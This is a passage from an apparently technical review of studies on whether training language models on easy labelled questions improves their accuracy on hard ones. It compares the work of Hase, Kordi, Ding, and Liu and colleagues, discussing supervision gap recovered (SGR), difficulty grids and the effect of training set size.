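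All of these comparisons use equal numbers of easy and hard training questions, all correctly labelled. But with linear probes, easy data more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard test questions when hard data cost twice as much, and on MMLU it also gave higher accuracy when 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong.

### Medium questions and a wider gap

Hase and colleagues also prompted Llama 2 70B with medium questions, to see how much of the loss from easy supervision a developer could avoid by using medium labels instead. Comparing only easy and hard supervision shows the size of the loss, but not how much of it is avoidable this way. The test questions were hard in every case.

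| Dataset and measure | Easy examples | Medium examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | 89.7% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| ARC, expert rating | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| ARC, Bloom level | 85.9% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 66.2% | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 23.7% | 24.7% | 28.2% |

On ARC, the difficulty of the examples made no visible difference. On StrategyQA, medium examples closed two-thirds of the gap between easy and hard ones, raising SGR from 72% to about 91%. On GSM8K, medium problems (four or five steps) gave one point more than easy ones, and hard problems (six or more steps) gave another 3.5 points, so most of the gain over easy problems required hard ones. The differences on StrategyQA and GSM8K amount to a few questions each, so the contrast between the two datasets is suggestive at best.

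MMLU has no medium group, but its college questions allowed the widest difficulty gap in the study. Hase and colleagues supervised models with third-grade and eighth-grade questions from ARC and tested them on these college questions. In-context learning with two of the models gave the following results.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama 2 70B, accuracy | Llama 2 70B, SGR | Mixtral-8x7B, accuracy | Mixtral-8x7B, SGR |
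|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% |
| Third grade | 51.3% | 57% | 52.8% | 64% |
| Eighth grade | 52.2% | 74% | 53.9% | 80% |
| High school | 53.5% | 98% | 55.3% | 102% |
| College | 53.6% | 100% | 55.2% | 100% |

Even ten third-grade questions gave Llama 2 70B more than half of the improvement that ten college questions did. SGR fell as the difficulty gap widened, from 98% with high-school examples to 74% with eighth-grade ones and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also saw some decline with probes and QLoRA, and concluded that easy-to-hard performance may start to fall once the gap is wide enough.

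Their caution is justified, because the fall from 74% to 57% corresponds to 0.9 points of accuracy, or between five and six questions out of 603. Third-grade examples did give the lowest accuracy of the four kinds in all four large models tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the models answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. The effect was also much smaller in Qwen-72B and the chat version of Llama 2, where accuracy with third-grade examples was within a percentage point of accuracy with college examples.

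The high-school examples came from MMLU and the eighth-grade examples from ARC, which covers school science but has no mathematics or computer science of the kind found in the college questions. Some of the drop in accuracy between those two levels may therefore come from the change of subject or style rather than difficulty. The comparison between eighth and third grade avoids this problem because both sets come from ARC, but the difference in accuracy is smaller.

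### Limits of a two-tier comparison

A developer who wants a model to answer college questions, and can collect labels for either high-school or college questions, can use a two-tier experiment to compare the two options directly. On ARC, there is good evidence that easy labels can substitute for hard ones. On MMLU, the estimate is just as favourable to easy labels but far less certain. On StrategyQA and GSM8K, hard labels probably have some advantage.

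The design gives one number for all the hard questions, so it can't show how difficult questions can get before easy supervision stops helping. Suppose training on two-step problems recovers 80% of the gap on problems with six to eleven steps. The benefit might fall gradually, from 90% at six steps to 60% at eleven, or it might stay at 100% up to eight steps and then drop to zero. A developer whose problems all have ten steps would recover at least 60% of the gap in the first case and none of it in the second, but the experiment would report 80% for both. Adding a medium group for training doesn't solve this, because the test questions still form a single hard group.

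The hard-supervised score reflects only ten examples in a prompt or 160 in training, so it is not an upper limit on what hard labels could achieve. An experiment of this size could not show whether a model would keep improving with thousands of hard examples but level off after a few hundred easy ones.

The test questions also need trustworthy answers, which limits how hard they can be. Hase and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to questions that are almost impossible to label reliably, however much effort people spend, such as open scientific problems. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

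### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of this two-tier comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. We would learn less from a repeat on the same four datasets than from the original, because SGR is only meaningful when there is a gap to recover. Llama 2 70B already answered 83% of the hard ARC questions correctly without examples, and labels would have less room to improve a stronger model. The experiment would need harder questions, and enough of them to narrow the intervals.

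The closest later work is by Kordi and colleagues, who used newer models and finer difficulty levels. They say their results directly challenge the claim that easy supervision alone can recover performance on hard tasks, and are consistent with the decline that Hase and colleagues saw when the difficulty gap became large. In the version published in 2026, Kordi and colleagues conclude that neither easy nor hard training data gives consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty.

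## Training on one difficulty level and testing on all the others

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one of ten difficulty bins at a time and tested them on the other nine to measure how far the benefit of easy supervision extends. This gave a separate result for each gap in difficulty between training and test questions. Accuracy improved most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. The improvement shrank as the gap widened, and in some cases the models did worse than they had without fine-tuning. The researchers first released the study in November 2025 and presented it at a computational linguistics conference in Rabat in March 2026.

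### The experiment

The bins come from the item response theory ranking described earlier, which reflects how often leaderboard models failed each question. A bin holds about 1,200 questions on MMLU-Pro but only about 76 on MuSR, because the datasets vary in size. The last column of the table shows how much one answer changes the accuracy on a bin.

| Dataset | Questions | Questions per bin | Effect of one answer |
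|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1,203 | 0.08 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,250 | 525 | 0.2 points |
| MATH | 1,324 | 132 | 0.8 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 132 | 0.8 points |
| ARC | 1,170 | 117 | 0.9 points |
| MuSR | 756 | 76 | 1.3 points |

The seven models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. All seven are instruction-tuned, which means their developers had already trained them to follow instructions and answer questions. Training each model separately on each of the ten bins in each of the six datasets took 420 runs.

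Kordi and colleagues trained all the model's weights in each run. They went through the bin five times, updating the weights after every eight questions. That comes to about 85 updates for a GSM8K bin and about 750 for an MMLU-Pro bin, compared with about twelve in most of Hase and colleagues' QLoRA runs. The models learned to produce the response but not the question. In the published examples, the response is the letter of the correct option for ARC and a worked solution for GSM8K.

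Training seems to have worked. The loss stabilized on every bin, and training accuracy averaged 84% by the end, although this figure may count individual tokens rather than whole answers. Weak results on other bins are therefore unlikely to mean that the models failed to learn from the bin they were trained on.

### How to read a difficulty grid

The results for each model and dataset form a ten-by-ten grid. Each row is a training bin and each column is a test bin, numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). Each cell contains the model's accuracy on the test bin after training, minus its zero-shot accuracy on that bin. The diagonal is blank because the training and test questions there would be identical.

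Cells to the right of the diagonal measure easy-to-hard generalization, because the test questions are harder than the training questions. Cells to the left measure hard-to-easy generalization. Here is an invented row for a model trained on bin 2, with the two accuracies that produce each cell.

| Test bin | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | 96 | 90 | 82 | 73 | 63 | 52 | 41 | 30 | 19 | 8 |
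| Accuracy after training (%) | 97 | 94 | – | 79 | 67 | 54 | 41 | 29 | 17 | 6 |
| Cell in the grid | +1 | +4 | – | +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Training on bin 2 raises accuracy by six points on bin 3, the next harder bin. The gain falls to two points on bin 5 and disappears on bin 6. From bin 7 onwards, the training lowers accuracy. A two-tier experiment would report only the average gain over the seven harder bins, which is one point.

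Subtracting zero-shot accuracy is necessary because accuracy falls from left to right whatever the model trained on. In the example, accuracy drops from 79% on bin 3 to 6% on bin 9, but most of that drop existed before training. Kordi and colleagues report the MMLU-Pro results both as plain accuracy and as change from zero-shot, and only the second isolates the effect of training.

Comparisons along a row still need some care, because the room for improvement differs between bins. The invented model already answers 96% of the questions in bin 0 correctly, so training can add at most four points there, but bad training could lower the score by far more. This ceiling partly explains a small gain or a loss on very easy questions.

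Comparisons down a column avoid the problem, since the test questions and the zero-shot accuracy are the same in every cell. They also match the choice a developer faces. Suppose the developer's questions are as hard as those in bin 7, and the column for bin 7 shows −1 for training on bin 2, +3 for training on bin 4 and +5 for training on bin 6. Labels from bin 4 would give three-fifths of the benefit of labels from bin 6, and labels from bin 2 would slightly reduce accuracy.

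These ratios resemble the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with bin 6 in place of hard supervision. Calculating the true SGR for bin 7 would require a model trained on some of that bin's questions and tested on the rest. The grid has no such result (its diagonal is blank), so training on a neighbouring bin is the closest substitute.

### Results by dataset

Kordi and colleagues focus on the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, and say that the other six gave broadly similar results. They discuss four datasets in particular.

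On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring easy bins, but its performance fell quickly from bin 5 upwards, the harder half of the dataset. This is the clearest evidence in the study that training on easy questions generalizes only to a limited extent. MMLU-Pro also has by far the largest bins, so this result depends least on chance. However, its questions come from many subjects, and the difficulty ranking does not account for subject. If some subjects are harder for models than others, the easiest and hardest bins will also differ in subject, which may explain some of the decline.

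On ARC, the changes were close to zero almost everywhere in the grid. Training on easy questions didn't help with hard ones, but training on a neighbouring bin didn't help much either, so there was little benefit for easy questions to match. The ARC grid is therefore weak evidence about whether easy labels can replace hard ones.

On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate generalization across bins, while the Llama models showed none for most bins. Some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to write shorter solutions rather than from better arithmetic. The models could write at most 256 tokens during testing, so a model that explains every step at length could reach the limit before giving its answer. Training on GSM8K's short solutions, at any difficulty level, could prevent this. Kordi and colleagues don't report how often the limit cut off an answer.

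Hard-to-easy generalization failed most clearly on BIG-Bench Hard. After training on the hardest bins, the model did worse on easy questions than it had zero-shot, and every cell to the left of the diagonal was negative. The ceiling on easy questions and the make-up of the dataset may each explain part of this. BIG-Bench Hard combines many unrelated tasks, and if the hardest bin consists mostly of a few of them, training on it means training on different tasks from those in the easy bins.

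Several of the tasks also have only two possible answers, so the kind of answer bias suggested earlier for StrategyQA could produce the same pattern. If the answer to most of the hardest questions is "no", training on them would push the model towards "no", which would help on other hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Kordi and colleagues don't test either explanation.

Individual cells are imprecise, particularly on the smaller datasets. If fine-tuning had no effect on a model's ability but changed whether it was right on a fifth of the questions in a bin, in random directions, the measured change would fall within about 2.5 points of zero on MMLU-Pro, 8 on GSM8K and 10 on MuSR in 95% of cases. Kordi and colleagues also fixed every random seed at the same value, so each row appears to come from a single training run, whereas Hase and colleagues averaged over five. A pattern across a whole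 grid that recurs in several models is much better evidence than any one cell.

### Neighbouring bins and wide gaps

The results repeatedly show the largest gains when the training and test questions are similar in difficulty, and declining accuracy as the gap widens, whether the test questions are easier or harder. Kordi and colleagues report that accuracy eventually drops below the zero-shot baseline.

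When a model trained on easy questions falls below the baseline on hard ones, the easy questions may still have helped slightly. Fine-tuning may lower accuracy by the same amount on every bin, for example because the model picks up a worse style of answering, while also bringing a gain that shrinks as the test bin gets further from the training bin. If the loss is three points everywhere, and the gain is eight points on the neighbouring bin and one point on a distant bin, the grid will show +5 and −2. This explanation is simpler than supposing that easy questions teach the model something harmful about hard ones.

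When Kordi and colleagues first trained models on MATH, using either the final answers or the solutions supplied with the problems, every model fell well below its zero-shot accuracy. They then had Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem many times, with three solved problems in the prompt for further attempts. Wherever a model's attempt was correct, they used it to replace the supplied solution. This gave them two versions of the training set, one in the style of each model family, which they used for the reported experiments.

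The replacement reduced the loss of accuracy on MATH, but it may also have made the bins less comparable. Problems that a model never solved presumably kept their original solutions, and most of these problems would be in the hardest bins. Training on a hard bin would then involve more of the original solutions, which had lowered accuracy. Kordi and colleagues describe no such replacement for GSM8K, whose worked solutions were also written by people.

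The patterns appear in both model families and at every size, so Kordi and colleagues suggest that the distribution of difficulty in the data causes them, rather than the model. The GSM8K results don't fit this well, because the same problems produced moderate generalization in Qwen and almost none in Llama.

Training on hard questions often improved accuracy on other hard questions but left accuracy on easy ones unchanged or lower. A high score on a hard test such as Humanity's Last Exam therefore does not guarantee good performance on easier questions, and Kordi and colleagues recommend testing models across the full range of difficulty.

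### Limits of the study

All six datasets are public and in English. The results may not carry over to other languages, or to fields where reliable answers are hard to obtain. Kordi and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in pretraining. That would inflate accuracy and could hide part of the effect of training, although comparing bins reduces the problem somewhat.

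Kordi and colleagues also tried two datasets that they left out of the main results. GPQA-Extended consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, such as avoiding certain words. A program normally checks these answers, so the researchers had to write a correct response to each instruction for the models to learn from. Each dataset has fewer than 550 questions, or fewer than 55 per bin, and the models showed no meaningful sign of learning from so few. MuSR, which the researchers kept in the main results, has only slightly larger bins.

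The study's most important limit for developers is that it trained each model on a single bin. Developers can usually combine easy questions with whatever harder ones they can get, and the study didn't test mixtures of bins or a curriculum that moves from easy to hard. Kordi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training data should cover a range of difficulties. This is a reasonable guess given the failure of single-bin training, but a model trained on all levels might also do worse on each level than one trained on that level alone.

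### Fine-tuning on Easy2Hard-Bench

An earlier experiment by Ding and colleagues does include a mixture of difficulties. They used three datasets from Easy2Hard-Bench, their collection of problems with numerical difficulty scores. They sorted the training problems into seven bins by difficulty and made an eighth group of the same size from problems of random difficulty. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group and tested every copy on problems across the full range of difficulty.

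| Dataset | Model | Training problems per group | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 372 | 1,000 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 120 | 359 |
| Chess puzzles | Small chess model based on GPT-2 | Not stated; 71,763 in the full training set | 5,000 in the full test set |

Ding and colleagues trained the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for three passes through the data. The chess model had learned from the moves of a million Lichess games, which did not overlap with the puzzles. It writes each move as three tokens, for the piece, its starting square and its destination, and all three must be correct.

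The grids for these experiments look like those of Kordi and colleagues but use a different baseline. Each value is the difference from the accuracy of the model trained on a random mix of difficulties, not from zero-shot accuracy. In an invented example, a model solves 40% of the hard problems zero-shot, 46% after training on easy problems and 50% after training on mixed ones. Training on easy problems would appear as +6 in a grid like Kordi and colleagues' and as −4 in this one. A negative value here means only that mixed problems were better training data.

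On all three datasets, Ding and colleagues found that training was most effective when the training and test problems were similar in difficulty. They call this pattern along the diagonal a "generalization ridge". The later grids agree with it, despite the different models, difficulty scores and baseline.

On GSM8K, the benefit shrank as the training problems got harder. On both mathematics datasets, models trained on the harder problems generalized much worse than those trained on a mixture. These results only partly match those of Hase and colleagues, though Ding and colleagues see them as consistent. In Hase and colleagues' study, training on hard GSM8K examples instead of easy ones gave worse results on easy test problems but better results on hard ones.

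Hard competition problems may have been poor training material partly because the solutions in this dataset average only 31 tokens, so many probably contain little more than the final answer. A model can learn little about solving a difficult problem from the answer alone. Short solutions can't be the whole explanation, because hard training problems also did badly on GSM8K, which has full worked solutions.

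In chess, the ridge was wider, so training on one level helped over a larger range of difficulties. Ding and colleagues link this to the small model and its specialised tokens. The chess experiment also used a far larger training set and a much narrower kind of problem, and any of these differences could be responsible.

The published plots are smooth contour maps that look more detailed than the experiment was, because each contains only seven trained models besides the baseline, and Ding and colleagues interpolated the values between them. They trained the baseline twice and averaged the results to reduce noise, and they describe the work as preliminary.

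For a developer who can label questions at every level, these results support choosing labels close in difficulty to the target questions. They also give some support to training on a mixture of difficulties rather than on hard questions alone when the target range is wide. They are less useful to a developer who can't get hard labels, because the mixed baseline includes hard problems. That developer needs to know whether easy labels are better than none, which requires a comparison with zero-shot accuracy.

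## Why the two designs reach different conclusions

Hase and colleagues concluded that easy labels are nearly as good as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues concluded that training on easy questions does not reliably improve performance on hard ones. Hase and colleagues' two-tier study mainly compares easy supervision with hard supervision, whereas Kordi and colleagues' grid compares easy supervision with no supervision. Both conclusions can be true if labels of any kind add little to a model's accuracy, because easy labels would then be about as good as hard ones and also do little for hard questions.

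The studies also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly base models, up to 72 billion weights | Instruction-tuned models, 1 to 14 billion weights |
| Supervision | 8 or 10 examples in a prompt, or 160 for a probe or QLoRA | Full fine-tuning on about 76 to 1,200 questions |
| Definition of hard | Mostly human measures | Failures of thousands of models |
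| Levels of difficulty | Two or three | Ten |
| Score after training on equally hard questions | Yes | No |
| Repeats | Five draws of training questions | Apparently one run per bin |

The two studies share only two datasets, ARC and GSM8K. The evidence for easy supervision is strongest on ARC, but scores in the grid vary little there. The GSM8K results are mixed in both studies. The strongest evidence against easy supervision comes from MMLU-Pro, on which nobody ran the two-tier comparison. So easy supervision doesn't clearly work in one study and clearly fail in the other on any dataset.

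Kordi and colleagues give three reasons why earlier work may have overestimated generalization: it relied on human measures of difficulty, used only two or three levels, and tested a narrow set of skills. The second reason is plausible, since Hase and colleagues also saw the benefit shrink when they used third-grade questions to prepare models for college ones. The third is weaker because Hase and colleagues' four datasets already covered science, trivia and arithmetic. Kordi and colleagues also list instruction following among the skills in their six benchmarks, but they left their instruction-following test out of the main results. Their three reasons don't include the starting models, the missing hard-supervised score or the training method, any of which could explain part of the conflict.

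### The effect of the starting model

Examples in the prompt raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy by 51 points on GSM8K, but by only six to ten points on the other datasets. Most of the GSM8K gain probably came from showing a base model what kind of response to write.

An instruction-tuned model already learned this when its developers trained it. Its zero-shot score therefore includes much of the benefit that Hase and colleagues credited to labels, so new labels can add less. In the invented example below, two versions of a model reach the same accuracy after supervision.

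| Version | Zero-shot | After easy supervision | After hard supervision | Gain from easy supervision | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 50% | 54% | 40 points | 91% |
| Instruction-tuned | 48% | 50% | 54% | 2 points | 33% |

Both versions score four points lower with easy labels than with hard labels. Yet a researcher would call easy supervision a success after testing only the base version and a failure after testing only the other.

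A low starting point also makes negative results less likely. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B with QLoRA on GSM8K problems of mixed difficulty, it reached 52.6%, a gain of almost 48 points. If a tuned version had started at 55% and ended at the same 52.6%, a grid would show a loss of 2.4 points.

Hase and colleagues included one instruction-tuned model, the chat version of Llama 2 70B. It did about as well on college questions with third-grade examples as with college ones, but this doesn't show that either kind of example helped it much. Neither study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model across a full set of difficulty levels.

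### When the ratio has a small denominator

SGR can be rewritten to show where it goes wrong:

SGR = 1 − (hard-supervised accuracy − easy-supervised accuracy) / (hard-supervised accuracy − zero-shot accuracy)

The numerator of the fraction is the shortfall, which is how much worse easy labels are than hard ones. The denominator is the whole benefit of hard labels. Suppose a model scores 57% zero-shot, 57.5% after easy supervision and 58% after hard supervision. The shortfall is only half a point, but the SGR of 50% makes it sound serious. Accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% also give an SGR of 50%, with a shortfall of ten points. A developer might ignore the first shortfall but pay a lot to avoid the second.

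The first ratio is also very sensitive to chance. Suppose hard labels add one point on a test of 600 questions, which is six more correct answers. Three more correct answers after easy supervision would then raise SGR from 50% to 100%, and three fewer would lower it to zero. An error of one point in the easy-supervised score moves SGR by 100 percentage points when hard labels add one point, but by only ten when they add ten.

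SGR is undefined when hard labels don't improve performance. This happened in a side experiment by Hase and colleagues, in which Llama 2 70B answered StrategyQA questions without chain of thought. Hard examples in the prompt did not improve its performance on hard questions.

The ratio is misleading when supervision lowers accuracy. If accuracy falls from 60% to 56% after easy supervision and to 58% after hard supervision, SGR is −4/−2, or 200%. That would normally mean that easy labels helped twice as much as hard ones, but here they did twice as much damage. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy in many cells of Kordi and colleagues' grid, so it was sensible for them to report changes in percentage points. But a one-point gain from easy labels doesn't, on its own, show whether hard labels would have added one point or ten.

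### The missing hard-supervised score

A gain of zero is ambiguous because the grid's diagonal is blank. If training on bin 0 does not improve results on bin 8, easy labels may have failed to transfer, or perhaps no labels, even those from bin 8, would help with those questions.

The score from training on a neighbouring bin can replace the missing score, but this probably overestimates the SGR. If gains shrink as the training and test bins get further apart, labels from bin 8 itself would improve the score more than labels from bin 7 or bin 9, so labels from bin 0 would recover a smaller share of the full gain.

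This substitute works worst for the hardest questions, because bin 9's only neighbour, bin 8, is easier. A gain on bin 9 after training on bin 8 is itself easy-to-hard generalization over a small gap. The grid can't show how much more the model would have gained from training on the hardest questions, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to hire specialists.

The missing score does not explain the whole conflict. Labels close in difficulty to the test questions tended to help more than distant ones, which is evidence that very easy labels do fall short, at least on MMLU-Pro. On ARC, no training bin helped much, so the denominator of the SGR would be close to zero, and the grid is not evidence against the high SGR that Hase and colleagues found there.

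### Two meanings of "hard"

Kordi and colleagues point out that questions at each human level of difficulty are spread roughly evenly across the IRT bins. A tier that people consider hard therefore contains many questions that models usually answer correctly. Llama 2 70B's zero-shot scores on ARC are consistent with this. It answered 83.1% of eighth-grade questions correctly and 85.9% of all questions. Sorting by the failures of smaller models produced a harder test, on which Llama 2 70B scored between 66% and 72%.

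Overlap of this kind can raise SGR without changing how well a model generalizes. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are hard for models and half are easy. Training on one kind adds five points on that kind and one point on the other, and training on a mixture gives a weighted average of the two effects. If the tiers match model difficulty exactly, easy supervision adds one point on hard questions and hard supervision adds five, so SGR is 20%.

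Now suppose that people sort the questions. Their hard tier is 60% model-hard questions and 40% model-easy ones, and their easy tier is the reverse. Training on the human-easy tier adds 2.6 points on model-hard questions (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1) and 3.4 points on model-easy ones, which averages to 2.9 points on the human-hard tier. Training on the human-hard tier adds 3.1 points on that same tier, so SGR is 95%.

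Hase and colleagues' data partly support this explanation. On ARC, SGR was nearly 100% when they sorted the questions by human judgements of difficulty, but about 80% when they sorted them by small models' failures. On GSM8K, where the number of steps correlates moderately with IRT difficulty, SGR was also about 80%. But 80% is high, so the definition of difficulty probably explains only part of the disagreement, unless the ten-bin ranking separates questions much more sharply than Hase and colleagues' tiers did.

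Choosing questions because models fail on them creates a different problem on multiple-choice tests. The IRT ranking follows the models' failure rate, so a four-option question that 5% of models answer correctly ranks as harder than one that all the models guess on and about 25% get right. Many questions that models get right less often than they would by guessing probably have a tempting wrong option, as the question about the rolling ball does.

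Accuracy on such questions can rise without any learning. If fine-tuning replaced a fifth of a model's answers with random guesses, its accuracy would rise from 5% to 9% on a bin of hard questions and fall from 95% to 81% on a bin of easy ones. This shift towards chance makes easy-to-hard generalization look better and hard-to-easy generalization look worse. It could have contributed to the losses on easy BIG-Bench Hard questions, but it can't explain why models trained on easy MMLU-Pro questions did poorly on hard ones.

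It also affects SGR. On the StrategyQA questions that small models found hardest, where Llama 2 70B scored 26.9% zero-shot, random yes-or-no guesses would recover 41% of the supervision gap.

Wrong reference answers could hide improvement in the hardest bins, because a model that learns the correct answer gets no credit for it. Kordi and colleagues found a few wrong reference answers in GSM8K's hardest bin, but these would hide only about 0.4 points of improvement if supervision corrected one in ten of the model's answers. They don't report how many reference answers are wrong in MMLU-Pro, which matters more to the dispute.

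### Prompts, weight updates and solution style

Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model's developers taught it, but examples in a prompt can't. The grid study also made many more updates per run than the QLoRA experiments, although the number of updates doesn't measure how much a model changed. Kordi and colleagues used a learning rate (the setting that scales each update) 20 times lower than QLoRA's, but applied it to all the weights.

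The best evidence that the training text matters comes from MATH. Fine-tuning on the supplied solutions lowered every model's accuracy, but the drop was smaller when Kordi and colleagues replaced those solutions with correct model-written ones.

The problems and their correct answers stayed the same, so neither difficulty nor wrong labels can explain the improvement. Something about the text of the original solutions had made the models worse, perhaps their brevity, wording or missing steps. An instruction-tuned model already sets out mathematics in a way that works, and imitating a different way can reduce its accuracy, whereas a base model that barely answers zero-shot has little accuracy to lose.

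Neither study measured this harm separately from the benefit of the labels. In a hypothetical example of how it would distort SGR, a model scores 60% zero-shot and would score 66% after easy supervision and 68% after hard supervision.

| Cost of the unfamiliar style | After easy supervision | After hard supervision | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| 5 points | 61% | 63% | 33% |
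| 7 points | 59% | 61% | −100% |

The shortfall is two points in every row. If training on each bin lowered accuracy by the same amount, comparing the trained models with each other on the same test bin would cancel out the drop, but comparing each model with zero-shot accuracy would not.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes to their disagreement. A better experiment would use the same models, sort the same questions by both human and model difficulty, and test each model zero-shot, after easy supervision, and after hard supervision.

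GSM8K would be a practical place to start. It has about 8,800 problems with known numbers of steps, but the leaderboard covers only 1,319 of them, so researchers would need new model answers to rank the rest. The GSM8K scores in Easy2Hard-Bench would not work as the model-based difficulty ranking, because Ding and colleagues chose the models whose results best matched human judgements. The experiment should vary one factor at a time and keep the number of training questions equal.

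| Factor to vary | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Base or instruction-tuned version of the same model | SGR is lower for the tuned version, but the shortfall in points is similar |
| Human or model ranking of the same questions | The shortfall is larger with the model ranking |
| Examples in a prompt or full fine-tuning | Only fine-tuning pushes accuracy below zero-shot, or it produces a larger shortfall |
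| Supplied or model-written solutions | Model-written solutions raise accuracy after both easy and hard supervision |

Researchers can test hard supervision without a separate set of questions by training on four fifths of each hard group and testing on the rest, rotating until every question has been tested. This would fill in the grid's diagonal. If hard supervision also failed to beat zero-shot accuracy, the poor results after easy training would be weak evidence about the effect of label difficulty.

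Detecting a shortfall of one or two points would take a large test. If easy and hard supervision led to different results (one right, one wrong) on 10% of the questions, a test of 1,000 questions would measure the shortfall to within about two points either way. The hard GSM8K test in the two-tier study had 333 questions, so with the same 10% disagreement its margin of error would be about 3.4 points, not counting variation from the choice of training examples.

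## How transfer depends on the amount of data and the training method

Whether easy or hard labeled questions work better for training may depend on how many there are. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues trained a model on more than about 1,200 questions at a time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied the number from 1,000 to 128,000 and found that easier examples worked better in small training sets and harder examples in large ones.

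They began with a simpler experiment at a single model size. They split two mathematics datasets and one science dataset into thirds by the length of the reference reasoning, the worked solution that the model learns to imitate. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on each third. They tested mathematics on Math500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and science on MMLU.

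| Training data | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math-94k | Math500 | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | Math500 | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | MMLU | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

The medium third was clearly best on one mathematics dataset, and the easy third was slightly better than the others on the second. In science, the easy and medium thirds were about equal, but the hard third was 12 points worse, a gap far too large to be chance on a test the size of MMLU. This may be because a small model that learns to imitate very long reasoning goes wrong before it reaches an answer, but Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

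The table shows which third was best but not whether any of them helped, because it doesn't include the model's accuracy before training. Both tests mix easy and hard questions, so a good score after training on the easy third could come mostly from the easy questions. The thirds are also relative to each dataset, and a solution in the hard third of one might belong in the medium third of another.

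### Varying difficulty and data size together

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues sorted the OpenMath problems into seven ranges by solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each range they drew training sets of eight sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 128,000 examples. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on these sets and measured the change in average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

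With a fixed number of training examples, accuracy rose with the difficulty of the training problems, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. At a fixed difficulty, accuracy rose with the number of examples and then levelled off, sooner for easy problems than for hard ones, so the peak moved towards harder problems as the training set grew. The larger model also benefited from a wider range of difficulties, so the best level for one model may not be best for another.

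Liu and colleagues found a similar result when they filtered OpenR1-Math by solution length. Removing the 10% of examples with the longest solutions improved accuracy when the training set was small but reduced it when the set was large. Removing the 10% with the shortest solutions helped only when the training set was large. This dependence on training set size may explain why some researchers recommend discarding easy examples and others recommend keeping them.

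Solution length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but the same pattern appeared when Liu and colleagues sorted the problems by the 1.5-billion-weight model's loss on the solution, or by how often a 72-billion-weight model failed the problem in 32 attempts. The best problems to train on were those that the larger model failed less than a quarter of the time when there was little data, and between a quarter and half of the time when there was more. Even the latter are far from the hardest problems.

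Larger training sets also meant longer training, because the models went through each set once and updated their weights after every 64 examples. Training on 1,000 examples took about 16 updates, and training on 128,000 took 2,000. Hard training sets also contained much more text than easy ones with the same number of examples, since a solution of 16,000 tokens is at least 16 times as long as one of under 1,000. Liu and colleagues report that the training loss had converged in all their experiments, which makes it less likely that the models just needed more updates on the hard problems.

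### The two gaps

Liu and colleagues explain the moving peak by two ways in which a fine-tuned model can fall short.

1. The model may fit its training examples but do poorly on new questions of the same difficulty. They call this loss the generalization gap. It tends to be larger for hard questions, because learning to solve them requires bigger changes to the model, and a few examples are not enough to show which changes are right. More examples reduce it.
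2. The model may do well on new questions like those in training but fail to carry this over to harder ones. They call this loss the extrapolation gap. It is larger when the training questions are easy. More examples of the same kind don't reduce it much, since even a million two-step problems contain no example of a six-step solution.

The invented numbers below show how the two gaps can make the best training difficulty change with the number of examples. The extrapolation gap is 30 points of accuracy after easy training, 15 after medium training and 5 after hard training, whatever the number of examples. The generalization gap starts at 10 points for easy training, 30 for medium and 80 for hard. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the examples halves it. Each cell is the sum of the two gaps.

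| Training examples | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 + 15 = 45 | 80 + 5 = 85 |
| 4,000 | 5 + 30 = 35 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 40 + 5 = 45 |
| 100,000 | 1 + 30 = 31 | 3 + 15 = 18 | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Training on easy examples gives the smallest total loss when there are 1,000 examples, training on medium ones when there are 4,000, and training on hard ones when there are 100,000. Increasing the number of easy examples from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the total loss by only nine points, because nearly all of the remaining loss is due to extrapolation.

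The square root comes from a theorem in statistical learning theory, which Liu and colleagues adapt to fine-tuning. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + C × √((K + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)) + C × T

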